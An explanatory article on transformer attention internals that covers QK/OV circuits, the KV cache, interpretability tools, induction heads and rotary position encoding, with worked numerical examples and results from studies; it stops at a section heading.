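# Inside transformer attention: attention variants, position encodings and context extension

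## What an attention layer computes and how researchers study it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. A standard layer has two parts. A small feed-forward network, which most papers call an MLP, processes each token separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens, so any use of context depends on it, such as matching a verb to its subject or finding a name forty pages back.

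Transformer attention is a short calculation that dates from 2017, and engineers have been altering it ever since. Plain attention takes almost no account of word order, so models need some way of encoding position, and the popular methods tend to fail on texts longer than those in training. Attention also needs more memory and computation as texts grow, so engineers have developed variants that store or compute less. Other researchers study trained models to find out what their attention layers do.

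### One head, step by step

For the token at each position i, the model keeps a running vector x_i, called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and every layer reads it and adds something to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, treats this property as central to the field. The formulas below, like most of this literature, leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

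An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. For the token at position i, a head does the following.

1. It multiplies the stream by the first three matrices to get a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The query represents what the token looks for, the key what it can be found by, and the value what it passes on. These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers, where a large model's stream has thousands.
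2. It compares the query with the key at each position j. The attention score is s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the query. Without the division, scores would tend to grow with d.
3. It throws out every score with j greater than i. This is the causal mask, and it stops a token from drawing on text that comes after it.
4. It applies softmax to the rest: the attention weight a_ij is exp(s_ij) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all visible positions. The weights are positive and add up to one.
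5. It takes the weighted sum of the values, r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.
6. It multiplies by the output matrix and adds the result, W_O r_i, to the stream at position i.

In a small example, the text is "dogs often bark" and the stream holds only two numbers per token, the first marking nouns and the second marking verbs. "Dogs" is (1, 0), "often" is (0, 0) and "bark" is (0, 1). W_K and W_V leave vectors unchanged, W_Q turns (noun, verb) into (4 × verb, 0), and W_O keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. The query for "bark" is therefore (4, 0), which matches nouns. Since d is 2, each dot product is divided by √2, or about 1.41.

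| Token | Key | Dot product with query of "bark" | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.894 | (1, 0) |
| often | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.053 | (0, 0) |
| bark | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.053 | (0, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.894, 0.053). W_O reduces it to (0.894, 0), and the stream at "bark" becomes (0.894, 1), so the verb's vector now also contains information about the noun before it.

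Even this toy example has some of the oddities of real heads. The query for "often" is (0, 0), so its two visible scores tie at zero and "dogs" gets half the attention, even though the query favors neither token. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight. Swapping "dogs" and "often" leaves the result at "bark" exactly the same, so information about word order has to come from somewhere else. In most current models it comes from rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

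### The QK and OV circuits

Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot product, and values reach the stream only through W_O. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used this to rewrite a head with two matrices in place of four:

q_i · k_j = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

output at i = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The product W_Q^T W_K is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. In the example, the QK matrix has a single non-zero entry, a 4 in the verb row and noun column, so verbs attend to nouns. The OV matrix has a single 1, which copies the noun mark. These products are useful for interpreting a head, but nobody would run a model with them because they are far larger than their factors.

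Describing an attention head by two matrix products, one combining the query and key weights and the other the value and output weights, makes the head easier to interpret. The individual numbers in a query or key have no fixed meaning, because rotating all of a head's queries and keys together changes neither the products nor the model's behavior. The split also separates where a head attends from what it copies. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. If the model has no MLPs, the second run is a linear function of the tokens and can be analyzed with ordinary matrix algebra.

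In a one-layer model of that sort, they could multiply the circuits out into tables over the vocabulary that show which earlier tokens the current token attends to and which next tokens this makes likelier. With some 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read in full. But the tables do explain one kind of error. Suppose a head helps to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV circuit takes only the source token, "keep", as its input, so it makes both "mind" and "bay" likelier, whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found errors like this.

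Larger models are harder to analyze. Deep in the network, the residual stream is no longer a token embedding, and the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are not linear. Rotary encoding also puts a rotation between W_Q^T and W_K, so the QK circuit changes with the distance between the two tokens.

### The KV cache

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, the keys and values of old tokens stay the same in every layer throughout generation. The software can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV cache. At each step, the model computes a query, key and value for the new token only, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the stored keys, after which the query is no longer needed.

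The drawback of the cache is the memory it uses. In the original design, with separate keys and values for every head, each token adds 2 × layers × heads × d numbers to the cache. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads with d = 64, so each token adds 18,432 numbers, or about 37 kilobytes at two bytes each. Over its full context of 1,024 tokens, the cache takes up 38 megabytes, which is small. A model of the same shape with a context of 128,000 tokens would need 4.7 gigabytes, about 19 times the size of its weights.

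Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* gives this as the reason designs in which heads share keys and values became the new standard. Reading in a long prompt raises a separate problem, computing time. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons (Singh, 2026, *Not All Attention Is Equal*).

### Probes, ablation, patching and sparse features

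Singh warns against treating a visible attention pattern as a causal account. Attention weights are easy to print, and for years people read them as explanations, but some of the attention they show has no effect. In the toy head above, for example, "bark" gives 5% of its attention to itself, which changes nothing because the OV circuit drops the verb mark. Researchers therefore combine attention patterns with other tools.

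A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form that a linear map can extract, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

Ablation means removing a component, such as one head's output, and measuring how the model's performance changes. It can show that a behaviour depends on the component, but not what the component computes. If performance doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss.

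Ablation, or removing a head to see what changes, is also easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and measured how well it predicted the fourth. One existing piece of code for removing a head actually zeroed part of the layer's output after W_O had mixed the heads together. Its estimates of each head's importance barely correlated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two sets of top five heads did not overlap. Huang measured the log-probability of the correct word instead of accuracy because the model started at 99.5% accuracy, where a head can contribute substantially to the model's confidence without changing any answer.

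With the method repaired, Huang removed heads one at a time. On fresh examples, removing one of the top five lowered log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But the same removals also hurt the model on arithmetic, and in a larger rerun Huang could not distinguish the extra damage to copying from chance (p = 0.274). The heads therefore matter to the model, but it remains open whether they matter for copying in particular.

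Researchers must also choose what replaces the missing output. A zero output never occurred in the model's training, so many researchers substitute the head's average output. This choice can change the conclusion. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studies how small models copy numbers into their answers. In a Gemma model, zeroing a single head lowered performance by 19.4 percentage points, while substituting averages suggested that a group of heads did the copying together.

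Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, inserts an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. If it does, that activation carries the difference between the two inputs, at least for this pair, though other routes may carry it as well. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a variant to test heads that seem to copy a name. It replaces the value at the position the heads attend to with the value for another name, then checks whether what the heads write changes accordingly. The paper bases its causal claim on interventions like this and treats attention patterns and OV circuits only as description.

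A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many match something a person can name. Features help describe what an activation contains, but they do not show that the model uses them in its computation. Barez and colleagues list known failures, including features that duplicate one another or change with the random seed. To show that a feature matters, researchers still have to alter it and observe the output.

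### The induction circuit

The induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads in different layers, is the standard example of a mechanism that researchers have explained. If a text mentions "Vera Lind" and later repeats "Vera", a model with this circuit will predict "Lind", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

The earlier one is a previous-token head. At "Lind" it attends one position back and writes into the stream, in effect, "the token before this one is Vera". The later one, the induction head, computes its keys from a stream that includes this information, so the key at "Lind" matches a query for whatever followed "Vera". The second "Vera" produces that query, the head attends to "Lind", and the OV circuit raises the probability of "Lind" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for this link, in which one head's output shapes another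 head's keys. It takes two attention layers, and they found no induction heads in one-layer models. They also found that induction heads work on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

The account has held up well. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trains small models on a bare matching task and tracks every head. At step 120, no head scores noticeably as either a previous-token head or an induction head. By step 200, as the loss drops, the first layer has previous-token heads and the second has induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses only the weights to measure how strongly each head's output lines up with what later heads read. In GPT-2 small, one previous-token head was the strongest writer into the keys of all five known induction heads.

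Researchers are less certain how much the circuit explains. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model's predictions improving as it reads more text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

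### When the attention pattern misleads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties: it attends to the token that followed an earlier match, and its output makes that token likelier. Many later studies measure only the attending. The usual test feeds the model N random tokens twice over and averages each head's attention weight, during the second copy, at distance m = N − 1, where the right token sits. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

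I = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) used a closely related score in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* and found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with a few as high as 0.98.

A high score suggests that a head helps with copying, but it does not measure how much of the copying the head does. When Wang froze the five induction heads of GPT-2 small at their average output, the model lost 60.8% of its advantage on repeated text. Freezing a group of 30 heads, which included those five and which Wang had picked from the weights alone, removed 94.7%. Random groups of the same size and spread over the layers removed only 1.9%, so general damage from freezing a fifth of the model's heads is unlikely to explain the loss. Part of the gap between the five heads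 and the 30 is expected, because the larger group includes the previous-token head, whose own attention pattern does not indicate a role in copying. The rest comes from heads that have almost no effect when removed one at a time.

A second mechanism can also produce the same behaviour. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words or concepts, alongside heads that copy token by token. When the token-level heads were ablated, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

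Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to produce the pattern deliberately. They trained models of three sizes on either natural text alone or text with short repeated strings mixed in, using the same amount of compute for both. They then removed either the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores or the same number of random heads, and measured how performance changed on simple tasks that the model has to learn from examples in the prompt.

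| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With repeated strings: induction heads removed | With repeated strings: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that the extra practice at copying created redundant heads, on which the models depended less, but the evidence for this is weak. Removing random heads improved the smallest natural-text model by 17%, which suggests the measurements are noisy. At 0.5 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random removal, the natural-text model loses less (10.4 points) than the model trained with repeated strings (14.1). There is better evidence that the repeated strings made induction heads appear in earlier layers in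 the two smaller sizes, and that these models did about as well on the tasks as those that had never seen the strings.

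## How rotary position encoding works

In the toy example, swapping "dogs" and "often" did not change the head's output at "bark". *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) states the general rule for attention without a mask as Attn(PX) = P·Attn(X), where the rows of X are token vectors and P is any reordering of them. Shuffling the input shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would therefore give "dog" the same vector. A causal mask weakens this symmetry because later tokens attend to more text than earlier ones. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reported that models can learn something about position from that alone. Most designers of large models have still added an explicit position signal.

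### Earlier encodings

The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), added a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. The vector for position p consists of pairs, sin(p·ω) and cos(p·ω), with a different frequency ω for each pair, from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. Li compares the pairs to clocks. The fast ones distinguish neighboring positions, and the slow ones distinguish positions far from each other. *Attention Is All You Need* also tried learning one vector per position from data, with nearly identical results, but chose sinusoids because they might work on texts longer than those in training. GPT-3 used learned vectors, which exist only for positions up to a fixed maximum.

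Both methods add a position vector to the content vector. The dot product of query and key becomes (W_Q(x_i + p_i)) · (W_K(x_j + p_j)), which expands into four terms, three of which contain absolute positions. The dot product of two sinusoidal vectors depends only on the distance between their positions, but W_Q and W_K transform the vectors first, so the model has to learn to use this property.

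Later methods put distance into the score directly. T5, a Google model from 2020, adds a learned number that depends on the head and the distance. Each short distance has its own number, while longer distances share numbers in buckets that widen with distance on a roughly logarithmic scale. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, so it needs no table of learned numbers. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), which introduced ALiBi, compared four encodings on inputs longer than the 1,024 tokens used in training. The figures are perplexities, which measure how uncertain the model is about each next token, so lower is better.

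| Input length | Sinusoidal | Rotary | T5 bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 19.34 | 19.33 | 18.80 | 18.66 |
| 1,224 | 20.54 | 19.38 | 18.58 | 18.40 |
| 1,724 | 38.24 | 25.66 | 18.35 | 18.15 |

Rotary encoding, which most models now use, did worse here than both kinds of bias. But ALiBi has the weakness that it always gives more weight to the nearer of two equally good matches. In a small task from *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), attention has to pick out the token at a fixed offset. ALiBi succeeded at an offset of one but failed at two, while T5's bias and rotary encoding succeeded at both.

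### Rotating queries and keys

In *RoFormer*, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) derived rotary position encoding (RoPE) from the requirement that the dot product of a query at position i and a key at position j should depend only on the content of the two tokens and the distance m = i − j.

When a query and a key have two numbers each, their dot product is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. This dot product must stay the same when both tokens move one place along the text. The simplest solution keeps the lengths fixed and rotates each vector by the same additional angle for each position. The angle between the query and the key then changes only when the distance between their tokens changes.

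Real queries and keys are longer, so RoPE cuts them into h pairs of coordinates. At position p it turns pair n by the angle p·ω_n, where

ω_n = B^(−n/h), for n = 0, …, h−1.

Pair 0 always turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before it by a constant factor. The original paper used a base B of 10,000.

Write R(p) for the matrix that performs all h rotations for position p. Undoing the turn for i and then making the turn for j amounts to a single turn for j − i, so

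(R(i) q_i) · (R(j) k_j) = q_i^T R(i)^T R(j) k_j = q_i^T R(−m) k_j.

When the query is at position 7 and the key is at position 4, pair 0 of the query has turned 3 radians further than pair 0 of the key. At positions 1,007 and 1,004, the difference is still 3 radians.

Complex numbers make this shorter. Treat each pair of coordinates as one complex number, Q_n for the query and K_n for the key. Turning a pair by an angle φ is then multiplication by exp(i·φ), and the dot product of two pairs is the real part of one times the complex conjugate of the other. In these formulas i is the imaginary unit, not the query's position. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, write the score as

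S(m) = Re Σ_n z_n · exp(i·m·ω_n), with z_n = Q_n · conj(K_n) / √d.

The two tokens determine the numbers z_n, and the distance m between them determines everything else. Each pair of dimensions contributes a wave, |z_n| · cos(m·ω_n + φ_n). Its height |z_n| depends on the lengths of the query pair and the key pair, and its starting phase φ_n is the angle between them before any rotation.

The result holds for a given query and key. In deeper layers, both are computed from a residual stream that may already contain information about absolute position, so the model as a whole can still respond to a token's absolute position even with RoPE.

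RoPE has no learned parameters and works well with the KV cache. The software rotates each key once before storing it and doesn't need to rotate it again as the text grows, as long as the frequencies stay fixed. *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 post by the open research group EleutherAI, reports 1–3% extra running time. The group also trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text with three encodings. Validation loss was 2.759 with RoPE, 2.801 with T5's bias and 2.809 with learned vectors, and RoPE still had the lowest loss in models about ten times larger. The gains were modest, but RoPE also leaves the score as a plain dot product. T5's bias requires the full table of scores for all pairs of tokens, which many efficient forms of attention avoid building.

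### A head with two pairs

With h = 2 and B = 10,000, the frequencies are 1 and 0.01. Let the query and key both be (1, 0, 1, 0) before rotation. Without the division by √d, the score is cos(m) + cos(0.01m).

| Distance m | Fast pair, cos(m) | Slow pair, cos(0.01m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
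| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| 311 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 628 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

The score falls and rises as the distance grows. It is nearly zero at three tokens and almost back to its maximum at six, because the fast pair has almost completed a turn. After division by √d = 2 and softmax, this key would get about 1.23 times as much attention six tokens back as one token back. At 628 tokens, the slow pair has also almost completed a turn.

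A real head has more pairs and a much wider range of speeds. Wu and colleagues give the example of 128 rotary dimensions (64 pairs) with B = 500,000, the base used in Meta's Llama 3, over 32,768 tokens. The fastest pair repeats every 6.3 tokens and completes about 5,215 turns. The slowest would need about 2.6 million tokens for one turn, so it completes about a hundredth of a turn. Of the 64 pairs, 22 don't complete a full turn.

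### Does attention decay with distance?

Su and colleagues also claimed that, with these frequencies, the dot product decays as the distance grows. This matches the intuition that distant words are less related, and it became a common explanation of why RoPE works. The dot product in the two-pair head doesn't decay this way, but with 64 pairs the waves might cancel more reliably.

*RoFormer* gives an upper bound on the size of the score. It adds the terms exp(i·m·ω_n) one pair at a time, sums the sizes of the partial sums, and multiplies that total by the largest jump between neighboring values of z_n. With many pairs, the total tends to shrink as m grows. This is correct, but the score can still rise while the bound falls. With only two pairs, even the bound oscillates. For the head above, it is 3 at distance zero, 1.17 at distance three and 2.97 at distance six.

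Some recent work still treats the limit as if it described the score itself. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) cites it as "strictly driving the attention magnitude to decay", and uses this to explain why models that process images pay less attention to the image as their answers get longer. The models may well do this, but the limit does not prove it.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) tested the claim directly in *Round and Round We Go!*. When they set every entry of the queries and keys to the same constant, scores fell with distance, though unevenly. When they drew the entries at random from a Gaussian distribution, there was no decay, and when they reused one random query and one random key at every position, there was no clear decay. Constant vectors are a special case because the query and key start out perfectly aligned in every pair, so rotation can only lower the score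 from its value at distance zero. When a pair starts out misaligned, rotation can raise the score. If the key in the two-pair head is (−1, 0, 1, 0) instead, the score rises from 0 at distance zero to 1.99 at distance three.

They also proved two results. The first is that when the query and key are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance. This is because rotating such a vector gives another with the same distribution, and the expected dot product of two independent vectors with mean zero is zero. The expected score would be zero without RoPE too, so there is nothing to decay, and the result is weaker evidence against decay than it seems.

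The second result undermines the claim more. For any non-zero query and any distance r, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. This key is a copy of the query with each pair rotated by r·ω_n. The score is then Σ |Q_n|² · cos((m − r)·ω_n), up to scaling, and every cosine equals 1 when m = r. In the two-pair head with r = 3, the key is roughly (−0.99, 0.14, 1.00, 0.03), and its score is 2 at distance three but only 0.01 at distances zero and six. The peak may be only slightly higher than scores elsewhere, as the score returns to 1.96 by distance nine. To attend sharply to one distance, a head needs vectors with large enough norms for softmax to magnify small differences.

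A weaker form of the claim holds. *CoPE* (2026) calculates how much higher, on average, a key that resembles the query scores than a random key. If all coordinates are independent and equally spread, this expected advantage is proportional to Σ cos(m·ω_n). The sum oscillates but generally falls, so matching by content gets harder with distance. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) finds that the decline is roughly logarithmic, because the share of pairs that have rotated far enough to lose their alignment grows as ln(m)/ln(B). With B = 500,000, that share is about 53% at 1,000 tokens and 70% at 10,000.

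How much a head's match weakens with distance depends on which pairs the head uses. In the Llama-style example, the slowest pair turns by only 0.02 radians over 10,000 tokens, so a match on content in that pair barely weakens, whereas a head that relies on the fastest pair loses its match within two tokens.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) found that trained queries and keys in Llama 3 form tight clusters away from the origin, with the queries roughly opposite the keys, so they resemble neither constant vectors nor Gaussian noise around zero. When the clusters are tight, the average query and average key approximate the attention score well, and this approximation depends only on the distance between the tokens. *TriAttention* (2026) works out the resulting curves of score against distance. Some peak at short distances, which produces local attention, while others peak at long distances,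 which produces attention sinks (tokens, usually the first, that receive much attention although their content matters little).

RoPE therefore lets a head learn to prefer tokens at certain distances, but not necessarily nearby ones. *LLM Biases* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing two identical keys at different distances from a query. Their scores can differ, and without further restrictions either key may score higher.

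### One QK matrix for every distance

With RoPE, a head's QK matrix at distance m is

G(m) = W_Q^T R(−m) W_K.

The toy head from "dogs often bark" shows how much this can matter. Its queries and keys have two numbers, so it has one rotary pair, which turns by 1 radian per token. Without rotation, the verb row of its QK matrix was (4, 0). With rotation, the row is (4·cos m, 4·sin m) for a token m positions back. In "dogs often bark" the noun is two tokens back, so the row's first entry is 4·cos 2 = −1.66, and the attention "bark" pays to "dogs" drops from 89% to 13%. In "often dogs bark" the noun is one token back and gets 70%. Word order now affects the result, and a prediction based only on W_Q^T W_K would be wrong for "dogs often bark".

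Each pair of dimensions contributes one fixed matrix multiplied by cos(m·ω_n) and another multiplied by sin(m·ω_n), where m is the distance between tokens. A head with 64 pairs therefore has 128 fixed matrices, compared with one for a head without rotary encoding. These 128 describe the head at every distance, so researchers don't need to inspect a separate matrix for each of 32,768 distances.

RoPE also gives the individual numbers in a query or key some of the fixed meaning they lack in a plain head. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, points out that the only changes of basis that leave G(m) unchanged at every distance are those that rotate or rescale each pair of numbers separately. Researchers can therefore ask how strongly a head uses each pair, a question that would make no sense for a head without RoPE.

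Bento splits G(m) into the static matrix G(0) = W_Q^T W_K and a remainder, P(m) = G(m) − G(0), which contains all the effects of distance. To compare heads, Bento divides the sum of squared entries of P(m) by that of G(0) and averages the ratio over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. Computing this average, ρ, requires only the model's weights. If ρ is zero, the head gives any given pair of residual-stream vectors the same score at all of these distances.

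Induction heads tend to have low ρ. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score ranged from −0.74 to −0.55. This makes sense, since an induction head has to find its match at any distance. Bento concludes that low ρ is necessary for induction but not sufficient, though a correlation doesn't establish necessity, especially as the ten strongest induction heads in the largest model, Mistral-7B, were spread over the lowest 30% of values. Bento also stresses that ρ measures what a head could do with position. A head with high ρ may still ignore distance on a given text, and the measure gives equal weight to all directions in the residual stream, including any that real tokens seldom use.

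Standard RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so the OV circuit's matrix, W_O W_V, is the same at every distance. A token one place back and an identical token 300 places back contribute the same vector, scaled by their attention weights. Distance can affect those weights, but it is not encoded in the vectors the head copies.

Rotating the values too, and then rotating the head's output back by the angle for the query's position, makes the OV matrix depend on distance as well. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) tested this in models of GPT-2's design. In a 354-million-parameter model, perplexity at the training length of 1,024 tokens improved slightly, from 15.64 to 15.52. At 4,096 tokens it fell from 840 to 311, but both figures are too high for the model to be useful at that length. The researchers have not established why the change helps.

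In at least one large model, the OV circuit also changes with distance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a single stored vector as both key and value, so rotating the key also rotates the value, which would write absolute positions into the output. To prevent this, the model also applies RoPE to part of the head's output, which makes each token's contribution depend on its distance from the query.

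## What trained heads do with fast and slow rotations

A head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, has 128 rotary pairs. The slowest pair takes about 58,000 tokens to make a full turn. Training doesn't change the speeds, but it can make a pair's coordinates large or push them toward zero, so each head can learn which speeds to use.

Barbero and colleagues looked for signs of this in the lengths of the query and key pairs. Pair n can't contribute more to a dot product than |Q_n| · |K_n|, the product of the two lengths, so a pair with very short vectors can't affect it much. They averaged the lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slowest pairs had the longest vectors. Fast pairs had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out, one that attends to the current token and one that attends to the previous token,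 whatever those tokens are. Long vectors in the fast pairs were a reliable sign of such positional heads elsewhere in the model too.

The queries showed nearly the same pattern on Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B also has its longest vectors in slow pairs, starting around pair 40 of 64, which turns by about 0.0003 radians per token. In Gemma, they start at about 0.0006 radians per token, although its base B is 50 times smaller. Both models seem to need pairs that turn more slowly than a similar threshold, and a larger base provides more of them. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, show no such pattern in either model, which suggests that the rotation causes it.

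But length only sets an upper limit on a pair's influence. Two long vectors at right angles have a dot product of zero, so they add nothing to the score. A pair that adds the same amount to every score also has no effect, because adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output.

### How a head finds the previous token

A previous-token head can use the key that scores highest at a chosen distance, with that distance set to one. Suppose the head gives every token the same query, ψ, and the same key, which is ψ turned by one step in every pair. The extra step makes up for the one position between neighboring tokens, so only the previous token's key lines up fully with the query. The score at distance m is, up to scaling,

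Σ |ψ_n|² · cos((m − 1)·ω_n).

The table shows this for pairs 0 and 8 of a Gemma-sized head, which turn by 1 and 0.56 radians per token. Both parts of ψ have length 1.

| Distance m | Pair 0 | Pair 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| 1 (previous token) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.97 | −0.01 |

Pair 0 alone barely separates the token seven places back from the previous one, but adding pair 8 cancels the false match. At 45 tokens back, both pairs nearly line up again and their sum is 1.92, so a real head needs more than two pairs. If the vectors are long enough to multiply every sum by 10, the current token gets only about 0.2% as much attention as the previous one. Slow pairs are little use for picking out the previous token, because moving one token along turns the slowest pair by about 0.0001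 radians, which hardly changes its cosine.

Barbero and colleagues proved that, for any fixed text length, such a head can put nearly all its attention on the previous token. A single head without position encoding can't, because when the text is a start marker followed by the same token twice, the two copies get equal scores and neither can receive more than half the attention. This impossibility proof covers only one head, and several layers together may still manage it.

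To test whether Gemma uses this construction, they compared real scores with the highest scores that the vectors' lengths would allow. In the first-layer head that attends to the current token, that token's score reached 70–81% of the maximum on the six tokens with complete figures. In the previous-token head, the previous token's score reached only 18–45%, so the construction fits that head less closely. That head doesn't need perfect alignment, because the previous token still scored at least 10.6 higher than the current one, which softmax turns into a ratio of at least about 40,000 to 1.

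Other heads attend at longer fixed distances. *WavePrune* (2026) summarizes recent work on "slash-dominant heads", which use fast pairs to produce diagonal lines in the attention map at particular distances.

### A head that uses both bands

Another Gemma head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as it is for the "m" in "I'm". Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text, which serves as an attention sink. An apostrophe immediately before the current token scores about 7, the start marker about 2, and other tokens between 0 and −12.

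Barbero and colleagues attribute the search for a preceding apostrophe to the fast pairs. The default comes from pair 118, which turns by only 0.0002 radians per token. For ordinary tokens, this pair's query is about (−4.1, 11.3) and its key about (11.2, −3.5), so their dot product is −85.5. The start marker's key is about (−2.5, 1.3), which gives a dot product of +24.9. After division by √256 = 16, the pair lowers an ordinary token's score by 5.3 and raises the start marker's by 1.6. Over 8,000 tokens, roughly Gemma's full context, the pair makes about a quarter turn, which is too little to change either sign. By the same arithmetic, both signs would flip beyond 11,000 tokens.

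The numbers for pair 118 are consistent, but they come from reading activations. Barbero and colleagues did not test whether removing the pair from the running model would make the default disappear.

Some researchers suspect that slow pairs in general carry information about meaning, because a match in those pairs still holds when the distance between tokens changes. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) applies the same idea to retrieval heads, which look up related tokens far back in the text. It saves computation by using these heads' slow pairs to select tokens, without computing the full score.

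### Training without the slowest rotations

If the slow pairs match content, their small rotations should be unnecessary. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. The unrotated pairs can still match content. The researchers trained Gemma 2B models from scratch for 10,000 steps on English Wikipedia and, separately, on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers, and measured validation perplexity.

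| Rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, B = 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All pairs, B = 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Fastest 75% only | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Slowest 75% only | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| 75%, under an older partial-rotation scheme | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |
| Fastest 25% only | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| None | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Dropping the slowest quarter of rotations brings a tiny gain of 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2. Each setting has only a single figure, with no measure of variation between runs. The experiment does show that the model can do without those rotations at a context of 8,192 tokens. On Wikipedia, rotating only the fastest quarter of pairs closes 83% of the gap between no rotation and full rotation. The case for keeping the very fastest pairs is weaker, since dropping them also slightly improved the Wikipedia result, though it made the FlanV2 result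 worse.

A later study, *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar small gain when it included partial rotation as a baseline for four models with 430 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Partial rotation had a lower training loss than full RoPE in all four, by 0.006 to 0.012 nats, compared with about 0.005 for the Wikipedia result above. Average accuracy on seven standard tests rose in two models and fell in the other two. Neither study tests whether unrotated pairs keep working at any distance, which is the main promise of p-RoPE. Barbero and colleagues lacked the resources to train on longer contexts.

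### Positional and symbolic heads

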